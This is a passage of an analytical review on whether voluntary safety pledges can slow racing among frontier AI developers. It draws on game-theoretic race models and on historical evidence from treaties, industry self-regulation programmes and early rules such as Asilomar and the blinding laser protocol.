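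Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this continuously. Two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is to the firms:

- When the danger is low, firms race, and no equilibrium of the main type they study has them pacing permanently. Even together, they earn more by racing.
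- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The intermediate range lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, so pacing is easier to sustain. In the intermediate range, the firms are again in an assurance game, but the danger to themselves takes the place of the penalty c. A voluntary norm is most likely to work in this range, because the firms only need to expect restraint from each other.

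Developers also need to notice a breach quickly. If those in the repeated example detected racing only after two rounds, the required chance of another round would rise from 40 to about 63 percent. Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result when firms can hide internal models until deployment. If danger is in the intermediate range, and even the worst danger stays below the upper boundary, pacing holds only when the delay in detection is short enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten this delay.

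Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals raises the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to respond to a breach. Having evaluators report whether a company is keeping its promise, without revealing how capable its models are, would avoid much of the conflict between these effects, although compliance and capability are hard to separate when the promise is about pace.

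*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose decision to stop is permanent and who are unsure whether their rival is the kind of firm that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Making detection faster can then at first eliminate the immediate-stopping outcome, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

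### What one company's restraint achieves

A company's credible pledge may influence rivals that have promised nothing. According to UChicago Harris, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down too when one firm credibly commits to caution. This supports part of Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but the effect requires a commitment the firm cannot easily abandon.

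*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint influences its rivals. In the model, three labs each put half their computing power into capability research, and the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A common rule holding all three labs to the same low level would reduce it to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27 percent of that reduction.

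Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because arriving early improves its odds of winning. At the level of research that the common rule sets, any lab would therefore gain by speeding up, so in this model a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

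Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord's audits might lead companies to do more safety work. But in the model, if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also race faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 percent comes from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a racing lab's threshold for accepting delay falls from 33 times that of a common rule to about 7 times. More importantly, each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so nobody can retaliate against a lab that breaks its promise. This is the main reason Gan is more pessimistic about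 pledges than Fudenberg and Koh. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were matching each other when they postponed training is a separate question.

### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

In many of these models, whoever finishes first wins the only prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that later entrants can sometimes benefit from the leader's research. A developer then loses less from a short delay, and its rivals can always punish a breach in a later round. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between countries, the loser of a safe race still keeps part of the value. The more it keeps, the less either side gains by racing.

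The models also use known payoffs, but no company knows the probability of disaster or the value of arriving first, and companies disagree about both. Small changes in the payoffs can change the outcome. If a lone racer in the illustrative example got 10 instead of 8, a penalty of 3.2 would no longer stop it from racing against a rival that paces. The developer with the lowest estimate of the danger has the least reason to wait, so an agreement can fail even if most companies have the payoffs of an assurance game.

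A two-player model makes trust look easier than it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include other companies and smaller states. If a developer needs all its rivals to pace their development and thinks each is independently 80 percent likely to do so, it can be 80 percent confident with one rival but only 33 percent confident with five.

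Most of these models also leave out governments as players. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments increasingly regard AI development as economically and strategically important. A government can make racing more expensive through fines or purchasing rules, or reward it with contracts and subsidies. In the illustrative example, a government could move c across either threshold, so a pledge that fails between companies alone might hold with government support.

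The equations may also be wrong about how people respond to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The data did not support an effect of risk level, which the study had planned to test, but falling behind did push participants towards unsafe choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same kind of game and chose more extreme policies than people did. Neither experiment involved executives with a company at stake. But if companies behave like the human participants, those that are behind are the most likely to break a pledge, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

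## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes, treaties and limits on sale

Governments and industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to compare members with non-members. None of these programmes concerned AI, and treaties between states differ from pledges between companies. But members of both choose whether to join, and researchers have debated for thirty years how to account for that choice when estimating the effects of membership.

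### High compliance may mean an easy promise

By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers had found that states keep most of the treaties they sign, with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, and that help works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* but disputed the conclusion, arguing that states may comply so well because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

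Downs and colleagues illustrate the error with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what their treaties require, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

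An assessment of compliance should consider how demanding the commitments were. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest using conditions at the time of signing, or the earlier trend, to estimate what states would have done. AI pledges also vary in depth, from almost none for a promise to publish a document the company has already written to a great deal for a promise to stop a training run it has already paid for.

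Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. A cut of more than about 37 percent would not hold even if the punishment lasted forever.

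World trade followed this pattern. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, members used sanctions only once. When they agreed to remove more barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The evidence from arms control is less clear. Some deep cuts at the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions, and Downs and colleagues could only reply that the collapse of the Soviet Union may have made those cuts easier than they looked. Their essay establishes that high compliance is weak evidence of influence, but they couldn't estimate how weak because they had no independent measure of depth for most treaties.

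### Did signing change what IMF members did?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an unusually good case for measuring this. A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promises not to restrict current payments to foreigners, such as payments for imports. The IMF does not directly reward countries for signing or punish them for staying out. A country that breaks the promise mainly risks its reputation, as does a company that breaks a voluntary commitment.

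In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons analysed data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76 percent. After allowing for economic conditions such as growth and the balance of payments, she found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, since a government that signs has more to lose by breaking its word.

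Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that much of the remaining difference was also due to selection. The IMF usually urges countries to remove their restrictions before signing. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell sharply from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before signing. Even long before that decline, future signatories were less restrictive than countries that never signed.

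Researchers can adjust for growth or reserves, but nobody has measured how committed a government is to open markets, which could lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. If the unexplained parts of a country's decision to sign and its later behaviour are related, some unmeasured factor probably affects both. Among signatories, the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions.

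After this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect in the uncorrected model. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because its requirements for joining keep out countries that would not comply and so let markets trust those that sign.

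Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and constrain them after they sign. Such a government may want to break its promise in a crisis, and having signed gives it a reason not to. They also argued that a government's good behaviour before signing might itself be an effect of the treaty, if the government is preparing to keep a promise it plans to make.

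Their statistical objections were more damaging. One variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable. She had also changed several things at once, including how the model treats the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only her correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose from 10 to 14 points. So most of the gap between the two studies came from her other changes.

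They then tried matching new signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. The two groups had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in income, trade and IMF lending. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot adjust for differences that nobody has measured.

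Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the question using a model that allows for hidden factors with fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points among countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points among those that did not. The difference suggests screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. But signing also constrained the signatories, and the effect lasted about ten years.

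This is the most convincing of the estimates, but it assumes that the behaviour of a country's neighbours affects its restrictions only by making it more likely to sign. That may be wrong, since neighbours compete for the same investors. All these studies still find some effect of signing, but the original gap of 50 points shrinks to between 6 and 24, depending on the method and the years covered.

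A gap between AI companies that signed a pledge and those that did not could shrink in the same way. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments and few frontier developers stayed out, so there are too few companies to run the same tests. But researchers can still follow von Stein in checking whether a company changed its behaviour years before the pledge or only when it was about to sign, which does not require a large sample.

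### A treaty with inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a deeper commitment for some of its members, since a country that wants nuclear weapons gives up a great deal by joining. Its enforcement also doesn't rely on reputation alone. International inspectors check members' nuclear sites, and other countries have sometimes responded to violations with sanctions or the threat of force.

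CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen statistical studies. Six associated membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The review considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) the most advanced. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

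They estimate a 6.65 percent chance that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a weapons programme, compared with 11 percent of members.

The main weakness is again that researchers cannot observe whether a government wants the bomb. Some countries joined the treaty because they never wanted it. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections then hindered them. In still others, a new government with nuclear ambitions inherited a promise made by the old one. All of them have reason to say they never wanted the bomb, so researchers cannot sort them by their statements. Nuclear programmes are also secret and rare, and changing the dates assigned to a few can change the result.

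Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of the inspections and threats that come with it, so it is evidence for a treaty with enforcement rather than for signing alone.

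### Responsible Care

Companies may respond to voluntary rules differently from states. The most studied industry programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in the late 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public had come to distrust the whole industry. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention, plant safety and transport.

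Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. The same distrust also brings lawsuits, inspections and new laws, so it is hard to tell whether a code caused the improvements that follow it. In this case the industry as a whole was already becoming cleaner. Michael Lenox, a business professor who studied the programme, attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

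King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), therefore compared members' plants with those of chemical companies outside the programme. They used the emissions that American factories were required to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. At the time, the association did not have outsiders check whether members followed the codes, and it had not expelled anyone for ignoring them.

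*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that any voluntary programme faces. Companies with poor records may be the keenest to join, since they gain most from a better image (adverse selection). A member can neglect the programme's requirements and still benefit from its good name (moral hazard). Companies that don't join benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

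Adverse selection into Responsible Care creates the opposite bias from the one in the IMF studies. Countries that were already open tended to sign Article VIII, so a simple comparison exaggerated its effect. Chemical companies that polluted more than others in their line of business tended to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison could make the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox reduced this problem by looking at each company's rate of improvement, but dirty plants might improve at a different rate from clean ones.

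Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with selection more directly in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, they used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict its membership. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members were roughly four years behind similar non-members.

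This method fails if the condition of a company's other plants affects pollution at the plant in question in some other way, for instance because one manager sets the budget for all of them. The emissions figures also come from the companies. But two studies with different methods both found that the programme brought no reduction in pollution, so it probably did not have a large effect.

In a companion study of roughly the same years, however, the same researchers found that membership cut the number of accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or about two thirds. The likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If that explanation is right, a voluntary AI programme should do more to prevent failures that embarrass or damage the developer, such as theft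 of a model's weights, than to reduce risks that fall mostly on other people.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Their study and the one by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cover years before outside certification took hold, so they are evidence about self-regulation without outside checks, not about the later programme.

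### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear power industry also responded to an accident by regulating itself, but it gave its programme much more force. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

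INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, reports its findings privately to the company's chief executive and rates the plant. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants compare.

A poor rating can affect a company's insurance premiums. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has the power to close a plant.

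*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, shows that peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, only after the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left.

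Rees gives another reason why the companies took INPO seriously. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power across the country, so each had a strong interest in how the worst plant was run. Chemical companies had a similar but weaker interest in each other's safety after Bhopal, because people could not stop buying chemicals.

American plants became more reliable, with the average reactor going from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, which removes selection bias but leaves no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules in the same years, and companies had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing. The evidence for INPO is therefore statistically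 weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, although the history of particular plants makes some influence very likely.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

All these programmes tried to change how members behave. A limit on what companies may sell can also change what they invent, and that effect is closer to the question of whether release rules affect AI development.

The classic example is the big American carmakers, which agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution controls. The Justice Department sued them in 1969 for using this cooperation to delay the technology, and they settled without admitting that they had. Whatever their intentions, fifteen years of voluntary work had produced little to control exhaust emissions.

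In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. No carmaker had a system that could make these cuts on a mass-produced car. The law banned the sale of cars that failed the standard and set a fine of up to $10,000 for each one, about three times the price of an ordinary car.

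The main solution was the catalytic converter, which turns harmful gases in the exhaust into less harmful ones. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a converter for cars in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and there was no market for a device that cost money and did not benefit the driver. After 1970 companies such as Corning and Engelhard, which made ceramics and catalysts rather than cars, developed versions for mass production. The government required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel. Most cars of the 1975 model year had a converter.

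The carmakers did not meet the original deadline, however. After a court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider, the agency granted a year's delay in 1973 and set weaker interim limits. Congress postponed the full standards several more times, so the limits on unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect only around 1980. It also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The interim limits were still strict enough to make converters the practical choice for most models. A technology-forcing rule can therefore work even if lawmakers misjudge the date, as long as developers still expect a serious limit.

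*Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) looked for this effect in American patents and found that companies patented more emission controls when the government tightened its standards. The study mainly compares stricter periods with laxer ones, because there was no unregulated American car industry to use as a comparison. Oil prices and foreign competition also changed in the 1970s, and a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. But without a rule, carmakers had almost nothing to gain from cleaner exhaust, so it is hard to think of another reason for so much work on it.

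### The Montreal Protocol and substitutes for CFCs

There is a better comparison for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved its deadline forward. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, so producers could not escape the limits by moving to those countries.

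Critics regarded the Montreal Protocol as another agreement that was easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues cite research which concluded that the protocol mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. On this view, companies had substitutes more or less ready, and governments agreed to a ban because a ban had become cheap.

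The economist Eugenie Dugoua tests that view in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. She searched the full text of patents and scientific articles for molecules that could replace CFCs, and compared them with hazardous air pollutants, other industrial chemicals that the protocol did not cover. If chemists were simply publishing and patenting more of everything, work on both groups would have grown alike. After 1987, both patents and articles on the substitutes grew much faster than work on the pollutants. Industry would have had little reason for such an increase if it had already finished the research.

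The method depends on the comparison group, and no group of molecules matches another perfectly. American regulation of air pollutants also changed around 1990, which could have affected work on the comparison chemicals. Mentions in patents and articles measure activity rather than success. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica only two years before the treaty, so some of the new research may have been a response to that discovery and would have happened without the treaty.

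The history of DuPont, the largest producer, suggests that expectations of regulation mattered. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s, when it expected restrictions, and wound down the search around 1980, when it no longer expected them. It resumed the search in 1986, during the negotiations and before any government had signed.

This also weakens the argument that early cuts prove the treaty was shallow. A company that expects a rule may act before the rule exists, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about IMF members. The findings on emissions and on invention can both be right, because early cuts could come from uses such as spray cans, for which other propellants existed, while refrigerators and air conditioners needed chemicals that nobody yet made on a large scale.

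### What separates the programmes that changed behaviour

| Programme | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Article VIII | The IMF, in regular consultations | Mainly reputation | 6 to 24 points fewer restrictions |
| NPT | International inspectors | Sanctions or the threat of force | Pursuit of weapons about one sixth as likely |
| Responsible Care before certification | The members themselves | Almost none | No benefit for pollution, fewer accidents |
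| INPO | Teams from other operators | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, the regulator | Far fewer shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| Clean Air Act | A federal agency | No sale, or a heavy fine | Converters on most cars within five years |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments | Loss of trade | Much more research on substitutes |

The programmes with the largest apparent effects had outsiders who checked compliance and someone who could penalise violations. In the Tuck School of Business article, King similarly concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He says they also give members a forum to negotiate new rules as the programme grows.

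Adding inspectors to a weak programme would not necessarily make it work, because members decide how much enforcement to accept, and they may accept more when they already want the result. Nuclear operators gave INPO real power partly because each feared accidents at the others' plants. The selection problem therefore applies to a programme's design as well as its membership, and six programmes are far too few to solve it statistically.

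Reputation alone had some effect in the IMF case, and Responsible Care had some effect on accidents without sanctions. In both cases, members promised to do what they largely wanted to do already. Governments that signed Article VIII generally favoured open payments, and chemical companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. Voluntary promises seem able to strengthen an existing intention and can help a member resist temptation, but these studies provide little evidence that they lead members to make large sacrifices for the benefit of others.

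The two limits on sale did make companies pay such costs, and also redirected invention, because a carmaker or a chemical company earns almost nothing from a product it cannot sell. An AI developer can still use an unreleased model internally, so a limit on release alone would redirect AI research less than the Clean Air Act redirected car engineering.

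## Earlier technologies whose rules came before the capability

Most of the programmes that researchers have studied statistically governed things their members already did, such as polluting or restricting payments. Scientists and governments have also written rules for technologies that had no practical use yet, or that no army had used. These cases are too few to analyse statistically, so the evidence consists of separate histories. The important questions in each are how early the rule came, whether it restricted research or only use, who enforced it, and whether development would have gone the same way without it.

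### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that take it up copy it and may make the protein it codes for. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. An instructor at a summer course objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Others soon did similar work, as the historian Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues copied first bacterial genes and then frog genes in *E. coli*.

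The first rule came the following year, in July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One was giving bacteria an antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and the other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, and four months later Stanford applied for a patent on their method.

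In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wear laboratory coats and do not eat at the bench. At the highest, they work behind airlocks, shower on the way out and filter or burn the exhaust air. Some experiments had to wait, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The pause had lasted seven months and had not applied to most experiments, so it delayed little research.

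Participants at the conference also called for the development of bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They expected these strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely. The rule therefore affected what scientists built as well as the laboratories they worked in.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a federal notice about their environmental impact, says they were stricter than the Asilomar statement. NIH could enforce them only by withholding money. In a briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) reports that other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded and that most companies chose to comply. The guidelines were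 also detailed enough for other countries to copy. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European advisers let each country choose between the American guidelines and a British set.

Companies had reasons to comply besides the example set by scientists. In 1977 Congress was considering bills that ranged from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium, so complying could help them avoid a law. None reached a floor vote. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies and other unfunded laboratories to report their work also failed.

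The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how much the guidelines influenced development. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used, apparently by mistake, a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the breach in February 1977 but kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

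Under the guidelines, copying natural human genes required a laboratory at the strictest containment level, because animal DNA might contain unknown viruses. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Genentech made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, ahead of its rivals. Arthur Riggs, who worked on the gene, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have made it first.

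This is good evidence that an early rule can change how people develop a technology. There is much less evidence that it slowed the technology, since human insulin went on sale in the United States in 1982, only eight years after the pause. The guidelines relied on a feature that developers could change, as did the computing threshold in California's vetoed AI bill.

NIH began loosening the guidelines in December 1978. In 1981 it exempted work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

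One explanation for the relaxation is that the work turned out to be safer than people had feared. In 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that Congress's technology advisers considered mostly unfounded the early fears that researchers would accidentally create dangerous microbes and let them escape. The Asilomar participants had wanted strict rules at first and looser ones if the evidence allowed, so on this view their plan worked. The other explanation, which Yi emphasises, is that commercial interests and a political movement for deregulation grew stronger at the same time. Both probably contributed. Because the hazards proved smaller than feared, the guidelines were never tested on a valuable product that was also clearly dangerous.

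The gap in coverage has lasted for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers natural pathogens and toxins. NIH would still enforce the policy through funding, and it asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions that receive no NIH funding.

### Blinding laser weapons

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people on the battlefield. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts and then campaigned for a ban. The experts expected portable blinding lasers to spread quickly once somebody made them.

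By the spring of 1995, two blinding laser weapons were close to sale. The Chinese company Norinco displayed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, though its official purpose was to detect and jam optical equipment. At talks that January, the United States had been the only country to oppose a ban.

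The American position changed within months. Human Rights Watch published details of the US programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. On 5 October, as negotiators settled the text, it ordered the army to cancel the rifle laser. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It took effect in mid-1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth country to ratify it (*Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998). Norinco appears to have withdrawn its weapon.

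A rule still under negotiation therefore helped to stop a weapon that was nearly ready for production. The Pentagon said it saw an opportunity to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon, and it referred to the talks. The talks also gave campaigners something specific to ask for, much as a published safety policy gives critics of an AI company something to cite.

But the Pentagon lost little by giving up the weapon. Congress had already delayed its decision on producing the rifle laser, and armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. A country that expects its enemies to copy a cheap weapon may also be safer if nobody has it. These reasons could have led the Pentagon to cancel the programme eventually, but they hardly explain why it did so that week.

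The ban is also narrow. It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, either as their only combat function or as one of several. Members may not use or transfer such weapons. Ten countries wanted to prohibit production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol has no inspections or sanctions and allows development and stockpiling.

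The protocol removed one application of lasers, but the underlying technology continued to develop for other military uses. Britain, France and the United States had insisted on exempting lasers that measure distance, guide weapons or disable optical equipment. American troops in Iraq later used "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, and in 2014 the US Navy equipped a ship in the Persian Gulf with a laser that could destroy drones. Dazzlers differ little from the banned weapons, because a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

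### Biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

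Several countries had already built biological weapons by then, but the treaty came before genetically engineered ones, since nobody had yet copied recombinant DNA in bacteria when states began to sign. Its wording was general enough to cover them anyway. Johnson reports that in June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding to its guidelines a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, and decided that the treaty was already broad enough.

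The Soviet Union was secretly doing such work at the time. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose laboratories tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an effort that grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

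In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected a weapons programme but could not prove it. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

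The convention gave other members little chance to detect this. It has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can only consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult anyway because a factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

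American compliance is also weak evidence that the treaty worked, because there is a clear selection effect in which countries signed it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before there was a convention to sign, and his government saw little military value in them for a country that had nuclear weapons.

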